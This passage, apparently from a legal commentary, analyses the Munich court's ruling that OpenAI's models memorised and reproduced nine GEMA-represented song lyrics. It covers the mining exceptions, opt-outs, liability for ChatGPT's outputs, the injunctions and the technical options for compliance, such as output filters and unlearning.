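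OpenAI had argued in its defence that its models are not designed to reproduce training texts. The judges drew on this argument to conclude that any copies in the models were unintended, so OpenAI had not made them for the purpose of mining. They added that deliberate copies would not have served that purpose either.

Courts sometimes apply a rule by analogy to a case that its wording does not cover. This requires a gap that lawmakers left by mistake, and similar interests in both cases. The judges were willing to assume a gap, since lawmakers may not have known that models memorise texts, but they found the interests too different (208). Preparatory copies do not threaten the author's income, whereas a copy in a model lastingly harms the exploitation of the work. Extending the exception would leave authors unprotected, because it provides no payment, and would make them bear a risk that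 only the developer creates.

To support this, the judges cited recital 17 of the directive, one of the numbered explanations before its articles, as support for the claim that the exceptions cause only "minimal" harm. This is a weak point in their reasoning, because the European Parliament and Council were describing the harm from the research exception, which they expected to be small because only research bodies can use it. They concluded that rightholders should receive no compensation under either exception, but they did not describe the general one as harmless.

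Article 7(2) of the directive would have given the judges firmer support. It makes both exceptions subject to the three-step test, under which an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. The judges made remarks about harm that resemble this test, but did not cite it in this part of the judgment.

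Lawyers disagree about how much training remains lawful under the ruling. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement Of Song Lyrics 'Memorised' By ChatGPT* (2025) concludes that section 44b can justify only the creation of the dataset, not the training. The Belgian law firm De Bandt reads the exception as covering training as long as the model does not memorise protected works. A headnote in the published judgment supports the stricter reading, but an editor, not the court, wrote it.

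De Bandt's reading fits the judges' words better. The judges wrote that the exception applies in principle to the training of models (193), and they allowed information from the texts to pass into the parameters. Training that extracts only information hardly needs an exception, other than to cover the working copies that software makes in the process.

### OpenAI's argument from the purpose of the exception

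OpenAI argued that the exception must cover any copies that training leaves in a model (99). It said the Commission's 2018 communication showed that lawmakers knew about the mass use of data to train AI and introduced the exception partly for that reason. OpenAI reasoned that if lawmakers wanted to permit training, they must also have wanted to permit the copies that training produces. Otherwise the exception could not serve the aim in recital 18, the development of new applications and technologies.

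The company also compared the analysis of texts during training to a person's enjoyment of a work, which copyright does not restrict. It added that any copies would not be permanent because they would last only as long as the model is in use.

The comparison with a reader supports the point that analysis alone needs no permission, which the judges had already conceded. It does not justify making a copy, because the freedom to read a book does not include the freedom to photocopy it.

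The wording of Article 4 could be read in OpenAI's favour, because a copy "for the purposes of" mining could mean any copy that arises in the course of mining, regardless of its later use. The time limit is a bigger problem for OpenAI. Article 4 lets people keep copies only as long as the mining requires, and section 44b expressly requires them to delete the copies after that. A deployed model answers questions and no longer analyses "Bochum", so if it contains a copy of the song, the permission to keep that copy seems to have ended with the training.

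OpenAI could reply that a model is the result of mining, and that the directive does not require anyone to delete results. This argument is convincing for patterns, but much less so for a complete lyric. Because OpenAI says it cannot remove a single text from a trained model, it might have to withdraw the model to comply. GEMA objected that the exception never justifies permanent copies (55). The judges did not rely on the time limit, but the Higher Regional Court could use it to uphold their result.

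The recitals support both sides. Lawmakers wanted to encourage innovation in the private sector (recital 18) and to avoid holding back technology, but they also insisted on a high level of copyright protection (both recital 3). None of the recitals deals with copies in a trained model. Researchers published their extraction of training texts from GPT-2 in 2021, two years after the directive, so lawmakers probably did not consider the problem. The Commission's communication shows that lawmakers knew about training, but not that they knew about memorisation.

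OpenAI's claim that the exception would lose its purpose depends on how often models memorise texts. In the experiments by Cooper and colleagues, most models retained little or nothing of most books. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, the exception as the court reads it would still cover much of the use of texts in training. However, a developer cannot know in advance which works a model will retain.

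The argument is strongest against the judges' remark that the exception does not cover training on protected works if nobody can prevent memorisation (209). Under that reading, a company could lawfully assemble a training dataset but not train on the protected works in it. The exception would still be useful for other purposes, because lawmakers also had government services and business decisions in mind, but it is hard to believe they wanted this result for AI.

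The EU AI Act of 2024 also supports OpenAI. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the copyright directive. This duty would make little sense if the exception had nothing to do with AI training. In recital 105, lawmakers also described text and data mining as a technique that developers may use extensively to build such models.

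The Munich judges had already accepted that the exception applies to training. The AI Act does not mention copies that remain in a model, and it does not change the scope of the copyright exceptions. It also came five years after the 2019 copyright directive, so it is indirect evidence of what lawmakers intended then.

A more recent source may help OpenAI more. Maciej Szpunar is an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice but whose opinions do not bind it. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) concerns Like Company v Google, the Hungarian case about a chatbot. It treats the questions about training as hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, but analyses them anyway. In his view, using works to train language models passes all three steps of the three-step test. This weakens any argument that training as such harms rightholders too much for the exception to apply.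 For GEMA's case, the important question is whether the test is also passed when the model has retained a lyric and can reproduce it.

### OpenAI's other defences

OpenAI argued that it could use the research exception because its parent organisation was founded as a non-profit, remains one and carries out scientific research. It said the court should assess the corporate group as a whole, and that the commercial aims of individual subsidiaries did not matter (75 and 99). This exception is attractive because rightholders cannot opt out of mining for research.

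The judges agreed that commercial activity does not automatically disqualify an organisation, but they rejected the defence because the OpenAI companies had not claimed to meet the extra conditions for commercial bodies (213). Even if OpenAI made that claim on appeal, a copy left in a commercial chatbot's model would be no easier to justify, because Article 3 also covers only copies that an organisation makes to carry out text and data mining.

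The company also relied on section 57, which permits copying a work that is incidental to the main subject being copied, such as a painting in the background of a photograph. OpenAI said that the nine lyrics were insignificant and dispensable compared with the entire training dataset. It added that Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive that collected much of the data, aims to gather as much of the web as possible and does not target protected works (101).

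The judges replied that section 57 requires a main work, and that OpenAI had not explained why a dataset should count as one (215). The first point is debatable, because the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation of the section refers to the "actual subject matter", not to a work. A simpler flaw in the defence is that it concerns the lyrics' place in the dataset, while GEMA was complaining about copies in the models.

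Consent was the last of these defences. In 2010, the Federal Court of Justice held that a person who puts pictures online without technical restrictions consents to image search engines showing small previews of them. Such consent covers customary uses that a rightholder has to expect. OpenAI argued that the rightholders had put all nine lyrics online or allowed others to do so, and that using web data to develop large language models had been customary since 2018 (109). GEMA denied that the lyrics were freely available online with the rightholders' permission. It said that neither the public nor rightholders knew about such models before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 (45 and 47).

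The judges did not settle who had put the lyrics online, although *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) presents GEMA's version as fact. They held that rightholders do not have to expect their works to be used for training, and still less to end up as copies in a model (219). OpenAI had called such copies a rare bug that it was working to fix, and a use that even the developer does not want can hardly be customary. Unlike image previews, these copies may also become impossible to trace to their owners.

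The judges' last reason is the most persuasive. If posting a text online meant consent to anything done with it in training, the conditions in section 44b would have almost no effect, because developers could rely on that consent for copies that went beyond mining.

### GEMA's website notice and robots.txt

Even if the exception covered copies in a model, OpenAI could not rely on it for works whose rightholders had validly opted out. The parties disagreed about how rightholders must opt out.

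OpenAI relied on robots.txt, a text file that a website's operator can use to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which parts of the site to avoid. For example, an operator who wants Common Crawl's crawler to avoid the whole site can write the lines `User-agent: CCBot` and `Disallow: /`. Compliance is voluntary, but a crawler can follow the file without interpreting ordinary language.

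OpenAI said that it had respected these files when it compiled its training data. According to the company, each of the nine lyrics came from a site that either had no such file or did not use it to block Common Crawl (85 and 86). It called robots.txt the market standard and said that nobody could expect it to name every source of the lyrics. It had three objections to GEMA's own notice (100):

- GEMA had added it to its imprint, the page of legal information on its website, only in 2024.
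- GEMA lacked the authority to make it.
- It was not machine-readable.

GEMA considered its notice valid. It had first declared a reservation elsewhere on its website, on a date the judges do not give, and it also required its licensees to declare one. It said that most of the websites OpenAI had named did contain reservations, and filed screenshots as evidence. GEMA also argued that robots.txt is a poor tool for authors (56). The file can block a directory or web address but cannot identify an individual work, distinguish between kinds of use or state licence terms.

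Where the notice appears should not matter. In recital 18, lawmakers listed a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable means of reserving rights. The German blog Dr. DSGVO quotes the explanatory memorandum for section 44b, which allows a reservation in the imprint as long as it is also machine-readable. The blog criticises lawmakers as naive about what machines can read. The dispute is therefore about whether a reservation written in ordinary German is machine-readable. Any crawler can download a German sentence, but it needs language software to recognise the sentence as a reservation. Such software has become much better since OpenAI collected its data, so the answer may depend on the date.

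The timing could also weaken GEMA's case, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before GEMA wrote to the parent company about the reservation and before the notice appeared in the imprint.

A more basic problem is that the lyrics probably came from other people's websites. The exception depends on whether the rightholder has opted out, but a website's operator controls its robots.txt file. A fan who posts the lyrics of "Bochum" without blocking crawlers has not given up Herbert Grönemeyer's right to opt out, and Grönemeyer cannot edit the fan's file. But a crawler that finds the lyrics there has no practical way to detect a notice on GEMA's website. If the fan had no permission to post the lyrics, the judges might also have to decide whether OpenAI had lawful access to them.

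On the Regional Court's reading of the exception, OpenAI would have infringed copyright even if GEMA had never reserved any rights, so the court did not need to rule on the reservation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's comment that the ruling undermines reliance on the exception, particularly where rightholders have opted out, therefore gives the reservation a role it did not have in the court's reasoning.

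If the Higher Regional Court reaches the question, the burden of proof could be decisive. GEMA argued that OpenAI must show, for every source it used, that there was no valid reservation, because each source involves a separate act of copying. OpenAI did not deny having a burden of proof, but said it had met it by describing its general practice. That description seems insufficient for nine specific songs, especially since GEMA's screenshots contradict part of it.

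### Moves to change the exception in 2026

EU institutions discussed the exception in 2026 but had not changed it by early December. On 10 March, the European Parliament called for new rules to protect creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). Parliament cannot introduce such a law itself and has to wait for the Commission to propose one.

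The Commission first issued a general call for evidence, then opened a more detailed consultation in September. According to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026), the consultation covered AI and scientific research, among other subjects. Responses were due by 3 November.

Much of the debate is about how to opt out. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the well-known free licences, complains in its submission *Key Issues* (2026) that there is no agreed standard and that AI developers ignore existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposes a common standard and an EU register of reservations. A register could solve the problem of the fan website, because a developer could look up a song no matter where it found the lyrics. The technology industry is wary of compulsory systems. Wham's *Copyright & AI* (2026) warns that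 the Commission could make AI development harder and more expensive by imposing opt-out tools that do not work, and prefers international standards.

Other proposals concern payment. The think tank Open Future argues in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) that individual licences will never cover most of the works in training data, because the largest developers make deals with the largest rightholders. It proposes a collective payment linked to AI training. The French AI company Mistral called for a European content levy earlier that year.

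Better opt-outs would not have changed the Munich result, because the court found the exception inapplicable whether or not rights holders had reserved their rights. A payment system would come closer to addressing the problem. The judges mentioned a debate about a new exception that would allow training despite memorisation and require payment to authors, but noted that no such law exists (209). Germany has little room to create one alone, because EU law determines which exceptions to the reproduction right a member state may adopt.

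## Who is responsible for lyrics that ChatGPT displays

OpenAI could still be liable for what ChatGPT shows its users even if it persuades the Higher Regional Court that its models contain no copies, or that an exception covers any copies they do contain. Someone who writes out the lyrics of "Bochum" from memory makes a copy, even though their brain isn't considered one. A recognisable lyric that ChatGPT displays can likewise infringe copyright, however the model produced it.

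Text infringes copyright only if it comes from the original, so two writers who independently produce the same lines do not infringe each other's rights. OpenAI argued similarly that each answer is an independent machine creation of its own kind (paragraph 103 of LG München I). The judges disagreed because the lyrics were in the training data and the models, and simple questions had led the models to output them (238). Months earlier, The IPKat's blog post on the Hungarian case, *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025), had made a similar argument. According to the post, a chatbot probably engages both the reproduction right and the right of making available if its answer demonstrably derives from protected text, and it may not matter that the model only "predicts" the words.

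The finding on outputs depends partly on the finding on memorisation, because the judges referred to memorisation several times in their reasoning on outputs. If the appeal judges accept that the models retained the lyrics but decide that this is not a copy in law, that reasoning is almost unaffected. If they consider the retention unproven, they will have to replace parts of the reasoning. Even then, both sides agree that OpenAI trained on the lyrics, and an exact match of about 75 words with "Über den Wolken" is hard to explain except by that training. OpenAI's better defence is that somebody else is responsible for the outputs.

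### The copies on screens and servers

When ChatGPT displays an answer, the user's phone or computer holds it in working memory. The judges counted both this copy and the chat history on OpenAI's servers as reproductions (274).

Section 44a of the German Copyright Act exempts some fleeting technical copies, for example those that only serve a lawful use and have no economic significance of their own. The judges do not list this exemption among OpenAI's defences, and it would hardly cover a saved chat.

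OpenAI also provides public links to chats, which search engines can index (10). The judges did not rely on these links, but a user who shares a lyric this way may be making it available to the public as well. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that GEMA wants licence fees for such further uses too.

### Making the lyrics available to the public

OpenAI disputed nearly every requirement for making a work available to the public under section 19a.

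| Requirement | OpenAI's objection | The judges' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the work | OpenAI has no fixed copy ready for users to call up | The possibility of calling up the lyric is enough, with or without a fixed copy (261, 262) |
| The same work | Chance affects the answers, so users do not get the actual lyric | Differences do not matter as long as the lyric is recognisable (262) |
| A public | There is none | Anyone with internet access can use ChatGPT (268) |
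| A new public | The lyrics were already online with permission | Permission for one website does not extend to another, let alone to a model (270) |

The judges dealt with the missing copy briefly, writing that communicating a work to the public means using it in non-physical form, so no physical copy is necessary. That is true of a live broadcast, but making a work available on demand normally means offering something that already exists, such as a file on a website. Just before this, the judges had written that OpenAI gives users access to lyrics "memorised" in the models (261). Without the premise that the models contain the lyrics, they would need to explain what OpenAI was offering before a user asked for them.

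GEMA can answer that users do not care whether a service opens a stored lyric or generates it on request. This argument works if ChatGPT produces the lyric fairly reliably. If it did so once in a thousand answers, it would be odd to say the public had access to the song. GEMA's repeated tests support its argument, although the judgment gives no failure rate. GEMA's fallback claim is that the outputs communicate the lyrics to the public in some other way.

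Each answer goes to one person, and one person is not a public. The judges therefore counted everyone who could obtain the same lyric, whether at the same time or one after another, as the Court of Justice does (267).

Google has made a similar argument in the Hungarian case, saying that its chatbot reaches no new public because users could have read the original articles anyway, according to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*. The argument works for links to freely accessible pages, which the Court of Justice has held reach no new public because the rightholder can still take the pages down. But in 2018 the court found a new public when a school's website displayed a photograph of Córdoba that a pupil had copied from a travel website. ChatGPT is closer to the school, because a model that had memorised a lyric could still produce it after the songwriter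 deleted it from the web.

### Who makes the copy

OpenAI told the court that the user alone makes the copies, because the prompt largely determines the answer and starts the automated process (106). GEMA replied that OpenAI has a decisive influence on the content and does not run a neutral copying service (60).

The Federal Court of Justice uses the criminal-law rules on perpetrators and accomplices to decide who is responsible for a reproduction. The maker of a copy is the person who technically brings it about (276). The Munich judges decided that OpenAI had *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act, because it operates the models, is responsible for their architecture, and trained them on data that included the lyrics. In their view, a user does not become the maker merely by triggering the copy with a prompt (277).

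In the court's view, OpenAI, rather than the user, is responsible for the lyrics that ChatGPT displays. On this view, OpenAI is more like a copy shop that keeps a book and hands out copies to anyone who asks for it by title than one where customers bring a book and copy it themselves.

The judges also wrote that the lyrics had been "selected" as training data. That probably overstates OpenAI's role, since much of the data came from Common Crawl and nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone picked out "Männer". Still, OpenAI decided to train on a collection that contained the song, and users had no say in that decision.

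The judges added that the result would be the same under EU law (279). They relied on *Ocilion* (2023), a case about an Austrian internet television service with a recording function, in which the Court of Justice considered whether a company gave an indefinite number of people access to a copy for commercial purposes. As the judges acknowledged, that case concerned the private copying exception, so it offers only limited guidance on who makes a copy in general.

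### Two prompts compared

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for the lyrics of "Über den Wolken", and it correctly displays the first verse and chorus. The user has supplied only the song's three-word title. Under the court's reasoning, OpenAI makes the copies on the user's device and in the chat history, and also makes the lyrics available to the public, because anyone else could ask for them too.

If the user instead pastes the same verse and chorus into ChatGPT and asks it to correct the punctuation, the same words appear on the screen and OpenAI saves them on the same servers. But a model that had never trained on the song could do this. The user supplied the text, so the user would probably control the copy. The public also gains no access to the lyric, since only people who already have it can use this prompt. OpenAI's riddle is a less obvious version of the same case, because its clues determine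 each word of the answer.

The court's test is less useful for cases between these extremes. If a user types the first of the four protected lines of "Männer" and asks for the next three, the user supplies 5 of the 15 words and the model supplies the other 10. OpenAI would probably be responsible, because the prompt is simple and most of the text comes from the model.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a user tricks ChatGPT into ignoring a safeguard against displaying lyrics. The judges wrote only that control could pass to a user who provokes an output. They did not say whether provoking an output means putting effort into the prompt or supplying the words. A long, manipulative prompt may not contain a single line of the song, in which case the user is responsible under the first meaning and OpenAI under the second. The judges did not need to choose, since GEMA's lawyers had asked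 for the songs by title.

Asking who supplied the protected text seems the better starting point, because it does not reward a provider for having safeguards just strong enough to make every successful request look like an attack. But it would be harsh on a provider that had done everything reasonable to prevent the output.

### Why the rules for search engines and platforms did not help

OpenAI argued that courts should adjust liability for general-purpose AI services in similar ways to how they have for search engines and platforms (110). The table compares ChatGPT with both.

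| Service | Where the content comes from | When the operator is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Image search engine | Other people's websites | If it knew or should have known that a picture was online without permission |
| Video platform, under *YouTube and Cyando* (2021) | Its users' uploads | If it does more than provide the platform, for example by leaving a video online after a specific warning |
| Online radio recorder | Broadcasts that the user selects | The user normally counts as the maker of the copy |
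| ChatGPT, according to the Regional Court | A model that OpenAI trained | If a simple prompt produces a protected text |

The judges replied that the rules for platforms extend liability to companies that only help someone else infringe, and that these rules do not protect a company that infringes directly (264, 265). OpenAI is responsible for what its models contain, whereas a video platform's users decide what to upload. GEMA added that a search engine sends people to the original website, while a chatbot replaces it (61).

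The judges also thought that OpenAI would be liable under the platform rules because it plays a central role, earns money from the service and has known since at least 2021 that its models memorise texts (265). This alternative reasoning is weaker. In *YouTube and Cyando*, the Court of Justice held that a platform's general knowledge of infringements is not enough, while a specific warning can be. OpenAI knew about memorisation in general from research on GPT-2, and GEMA formally warned it in November 2024 about infringements of the rights in these songs. Under the platform rules, OpenAI might therefore avoid liability for earlier answers but not for those it allowed after the warning, which could reduce the damages.

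The Court of Justice decided *YouTube and Cyando* under older rules. Article 17 of the 2019 directive is stricter, and requires large platforms that share their users' uploads to get permission for the works users post. Without permission, a platform escapes liability only if it made its best efforts to obtain a licence and to block works that rightholders had identified. OpenAI might therefore still have to deal with GEMA even if it were treated like a platform.

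Advocate General Szpunar's opinion in the Hungarian case may be more useful to OpenAI. The questions about chatbot answers, which he considers relevant to that dispute, concern press articles that Google's chatbot retrieves from the web while preparing an answer. According to *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* (2026), in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, he considers the provider responsible if its business model includes such use of the articles or if it failed to take adequate measures to prevent it. In his view, the provider generally infringes the right of making available if an article's wording is systematically recognisable in answers to relevant questions.

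Applied to lyrics, this test would give OpenAI two arguments that the Regional Court hardly considered. OpenAI says that regurgitation is a rare bug and that it takes many measures to prevent it, so it could deny that displaying memorised songs is part of its business. GEMA would point to the company's advertising slogan, "Get answers", and say that users expect a knowledge database (48). The Higher Regional Court might then have to examine how good OpenAI's safeguards were, including any output filters, and how consistently ChatGPT produced the lyrics.

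The Court of Justice had not ruled by early December 2026. It could treat memorised text more strictly than retrieved text, because no third party's website supplies the memorised text when the chatbot answers.

### Altered and partial lyrics

OpenAI objected that some fragments were too short for protection and that ChatGPT's errors had made other passages sufficiently different from the originals (104). The judges asked whether creative elements of the original were still recognisable in the output. The overall impression did not matter (243). They took this approach partly from Szpunar's earlier opinion in *Mio*, a case on furniture design.

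Lyrics that ChatGPT displays infringe copyright if they reproduce even one recognisable creative element of the original. A faithful chorus therefore infringes even if ChatGPT invents the verses around it.

For short passages, the judges also had to show that the fragment was creative in itself, because a line that anyone might have written would not be protected even if ChatGPT had copied it exactly. In "Männer", they pointed to the four parallel lines and the contrast between outward strength and inner fragility (249). In "36 Grad", they mentioned the rhymes and the reversal of a common saying about life being hard (246).

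Under section 23, a new work that keeps a sufficient distance from an older one needs no permission. GEMA argued that this rule covers only human creations, not AI outputs (63). The judges did not decide this point because they found the outputs too close to the originals in any case.

ChatGPT may still describe a song, for example by telling a user that "Über den Wolken" is about watching a plane take off and imagining freedom above the clouds. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Szpunar draws a similar line for news. Facts can be reused, but an answer can infringe if it lets readers skip the article. The exact words account for much more of the value of a lyric than of a news article.

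### Quotation, parody and private copying

The exception for quotation in section 51 requires a purpose, such as illustrating a point or discussing the work. The judges held that a language model is structurally unable to pursue one (285). They could have rejected the defence on the facts alone, because GEMA's lawyers had simply asked for the lyrics and ChatGPT was not discussing them. A pupil who asks ChatGPT to analyse two lines of "Männer", by contrast, has a purpose, and it is debatable whether the law should ignore it because software writes the answer.

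Section 51a covers caricature, parody and pastiche. The judges discussed only pastiche, a form of artistic imitation. They required artistic engagement with the original and found none in the model or in the lawyers' plain questions (287). The same reasoning would rule out a parody defence, because ChatGPT's invented verses were mistakes, not attempts to comment on the song or make fun of it.

The private copying exception in section 53 allows individuals to make copies for private, non-commercial use, so whether it applies depends on who makes the copy. The judges treated OpenAI, a company, as the maker, so the exception could not apply (289). If the Higher Regional Court treated the user as the maker, some users might be able to rely on the exception, though not those using ChatGPT for a business. But the exception covers only copying, so it would not apply to the claim that OpenAI makes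 the lyrics available to the public.

The text and data mining exceptions did not apply for a similar reason. They do not cover making works available, and OpenAI had not explained how displaying a lyric to a user could serve data analysis (282, 283).

### False lyrics under an author's name

GEMA argued that crediting lyricists with garbled texts violated their general right of personality, because it was like attributing statements to people who never made them (65). The judges rejected this claim. They said the right protects people only from being credited with someone else's work, and cited a 1989 case about forged paintings signed with the painter Emil Nolde's name. The lyricists, however, had written the songs that ChatGPT altered, and distortion of an author's own work is a matter for copyright (305).

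The judges also noted that the false credits affected the lyricists only in their professional lives. German law protects professional life less strongly than private life, generally only against serious consequences such as stigmatisation or social exclusion (306).

The distinction is less clear for a wholly invented verse. The judges avoided the problem by treating each chat as one altered version of the song. OpenAI wants the courts to assess each answer separately, which could weaken its case here, because an invented verse of "Männer", taken on its own, is a text Herbert Grönemeyer never wrote. Crediting him with it looks more like the forged signature.

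As a fallback, GEMA relied on section 13, which gives authors the right to decide how they are credited on their work. The judges dismissed this claim as unnecessary because OpenAI may not use the altered lyrics at all (307). That reason would no longer apply if OpenAI got the order on outputs overturned, but the appeal judges could restore the claim only if GEMA had challenged its dismissal.

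## What the ruling orders and what compliance would take

The Regional Court issued two injunctions, which order OpenAI to stop keeping copies of the lyrics in its models and to stop reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. A filter that blocked the lyrics of "Bochum" from ChatGPT's answers could satisfy the second injunction but not the first.

### The orders and the sums

The last column shows how much security GEMA must post if it wants to enforce an order before the appeal is decided.

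| Subject | What the court ordered | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI must stop copying the nine lyrics, in whole or in part, in language models | €200,000 |
| Outputs | OpenAI must stop copying them or making them available in a chatbot's answers, even in altered form | €200,000 |
| Disclosure | OpenAI must list the number and extent of its infringements and its revenue from them | €40,000 |
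| Damages | OpenAI is liable for past and future harm; no sum yet | None, as there is nothing to enforce yet |
| Publication | GEMA may print the orders on a quarter-page of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at OpenAI's expense | €20,000 |
| Warning letter | OpenAI must pay €4,620.70 plus interest | 110% of the sum |
| Costs of the case | OpenAI bears 80% and GEMA 20% | 110% of the sum |

Each breach of an injunction can cost OpenAI up to €250,000. The court can also order up to six months' detention, which OpenAI's managers would serve. Under German law, GEMA would have to apply for a fine, the court would have to find OpenAI at fault, and the money would go to the state.

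The disclosure order goes back to the day each company began offering ChatGPT in Europe. OpenAI complained that it could not tell "number" from "extent", and GEMA explained that the extent includes how much of each lyric OpenAI used (LG München I, paragraph 139). The judges saw no reason to think that complying would take excessive work (paragraph 293), but they did not discuss how OpenAI would find nine songs in several years of chats.

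Revenue is also hard to attribute to the lyrics, because a subscriber pays one fee for everything ChatGPT does. The order covers income from the infringements, but in paragraph 139 the judges interpret "income" as all of the defendants' income. Under that reading, the lyrics' share of the income would not have to be settled until the parties argue about damages.

German law offers three ways to calculate damages: the rightholder's loss, the infringer's profit, or the licence fee that reasonable parties would have agreed. The licence fee seems the most practical basis, since OpenAI never sold the lyrics separately. GEMA's prices could therefore affect the damages even if OpenAI never buys a licence.

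### Enforcement before the appeal is decided

The security protects OpenAI in case GEMA enforces an order and the Higher Regional Court then overturns it. The security has little practical use for the newspaper notice, because GEMA may publish the notice only once the ruling is final.

OpenAI wanted the court to base the security on its revenue in Germany, arguing that the order on models would force it to close its service there (117). It counted the profits it would lose during the roughly 18 months before an appeal hearing and the wait for a decision afterward. The judges replied that OpenAI itself had said training a new model would take six months, and that it would have to limit its losses by training one (315).

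The judges also found the claimed loss poorly supported. OpenAI had given only a flat percentage of its gross margin on subscriptions, without explaining whether it had deducted the costs it would save, and had offered no evidence. They based the security on GEMA's figures for the relative value of its claims (313).

Enforcing the ruling is risky for GEMA, even with such low security. Under section 717 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a party that enforces a ruling must compensate its opponent if a higher court overturns the ruling, even if the party did nothing wrong. The security does not cap this liability, so if OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Germany and then won its appeal, GEMA could owe far more than €200,000.

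By early December 2026, no reports had emerged that GEMA had enforced the orders. GEMA's general counsel, Kai Welp, discussed the ruling in spring 2026 on *Generative KI und die Musikbranche*, a podcast by ZEVEDI, a German research centre on digitalisation. He described the ruling's effect as a signal to the industry and to politicians, and did not mention enforcement.

Until GEMA posts the security, it cannot have OpenAI fined for ignoring the injunctions. This may help explain why OpenAI told the judges that it might have to leave Germany, but said after the ruling that the decision "does not impact the millions of people, businesses, and developers in Germany", as Klos reported.

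OpenAI has not publicly attributed any change in its products to the ruling. GPT-4 was no longer available in ChatGPT in Germany by the time of the hearing. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that few people still chose it.

### Whether the injunction covers newer models

The ruling probably covers more than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, although Klos writes that it applies only to those two. The order forbids copying the lyrics in "language models" and then refers to the two models as the place where this happened. German courts also extend an injunction to later acts that are essentially the same, so that a company cannot escape it with a trivial change.

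The judges expected some argument about the ban's limits. They wrote that a new lawsuit over every further partial use or alteration would be inefficient, and that OpenAI could be trusted to work out which other acts the ban covers (135 and 136).

A newer model that contained the lyrics of "Atemlos" would probably breach the order. But the ruling does not establish what GPT-5 or its successors have retained, so GEMA would have to prove that they contain the lyrics before a court could fine OpenAI.

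### What each way of complying achieves

| Measure | Satisfies the order on outputs? | Satisfies the order on models? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter ChatGPT's answers | Yes, if the filter also catches altered lyrics | No |
| Adjust the model so that it no longer produces the lyrics | Largely | Doubtful |
| Train a new model without the lyrics | Largely | Yes, if no copies slip through |
| Withdraw the model | Yes, for that model | Yes, once it is off German servers |
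| Host the model outside Germany | No | Probably |
| Buy a licence | Yes | Yes |

### Filtering the answers

OpenAI knows which nine texts it must block, so a program could compare each answer with them before the user sees it. This comparison is difficult because the order also covers altered lyrics, and ChatGPT altered all nine.

A filter that blocks any answer sharing ten consecutive words with one of the songs could miss a slightly altered chorus. If ChatGPT changed the 9th and 18th words of the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad", the longest match would be only eight words, but listeners would still recognise the song. A filter that also blocks close matches would catch this version, but it would block some legitimate requests too, such as one from a user who pastes in the chorus and asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling.

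The judgment records as undisputed that researchers have found no complete way to stop models from reproducing training texts, or to keep such texts from reaching users, whatever the prompt (25). Blocking nine known songs is much easier. If a lyric still got past a carefully built filter, OpenAI could argue that it was not at fault and should not pay a fine.

OpenAI says it already takes measures to prevent the repetition of training texts (83). The judges' summary does not describe these measures or explain why they failed to prevent the repetition of some of Germany's best-known lyrics.

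A filter does not change a model's parameters. In its lawsuit against Suno, a music-generation service, GEMA argued that Suno's safeguards could only prevent infringing outputs and did not address memorisation (LG München I, 2026, paragraph 37). The same chamber decided that case on 31 July 2026. The OpenAI ruling supports GEMA's argument, because the judges held that a text can be a copy even if it is hard to extract.

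A filter that reliably blocks the lyrics would make the order on models difficult to enforce. GEMA proved its case with ChatGPT's answers, and if newer models never display the lyrics, GEMA will need other evidence of what those models contain, such as token probabilities or a court-ordered inspection.

### Removing a lyric from a trained model

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a particular text. Retraining the model from scratch without the text does this exactly, but takes as much computation as the original training. Researchers have therefore developed approximate methods that need less computation, and many of these partly reverse the training process.

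Training normally lowers the loss, or prediction error. A common unlearning method raises the loss on the text to be forgotten while keeping it low on other texts. It adjusts the parameters to minimise:

λ × (loss on texts to keep) − (loss on the text to forget)

The number λ sets how much weight the method gives to preserving the model's other abilities. If λ is too low, the model may lose its ability to use German along with the lyrics of "Bochum", and if it is too high, the model may still be able to reproduce the lyrics.

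In *MUSE* (2024), Shi, Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on the *Harry Potter* books and on news articles. Most methods reduced word-for-word repetition, but they often damaged the model's general abilities and worked poorly when removal requests came one after another. A collecting society with a large repertoire could make many such requests in succession.

The forgotten text may also come back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues rounded the parameters of models that had been through unlearning, a routine way to save memory. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after, so much of it had evidently remained in the parameters.

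OpenAI told the court that unlearning a particular text is not possible (84). These results support that statement if it meant that a text cannot be reliably removed without retraining. The statement is too strong if it meant that nothing can be done to a finished model, since OpenAI says it repeatedly adjusts the parameters after training so that its models do not produce unwanted content (83).

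Whether such an adjustment would satisfy the order on models depends on how thorough it is, because the judges' test is whether the model contains the lyrics in reproducible form. It would be hard to say that a copy remained if even OpenAI's engineers, with full access to the parameters, could no longer recover "Bochum". But if simply rounding the parameters brought the song back, GEMA could argue that the model had contained it all along.

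### Training a new model

GEMA told the court that OpenAI could train a model on data it had effectively cleared of duplicates, or buy licences for the texts it uses (70). Removing duplicates lowers the risk of memorisation but does not eliminate it. For nine known songs, OpenAI could instead search the training data for every version of the lyrics and delete them. Some lines would probably survive in concert reviews, forum posts and articles that quote them, but the model would be much less likely to memorise a whole song from these quotations.

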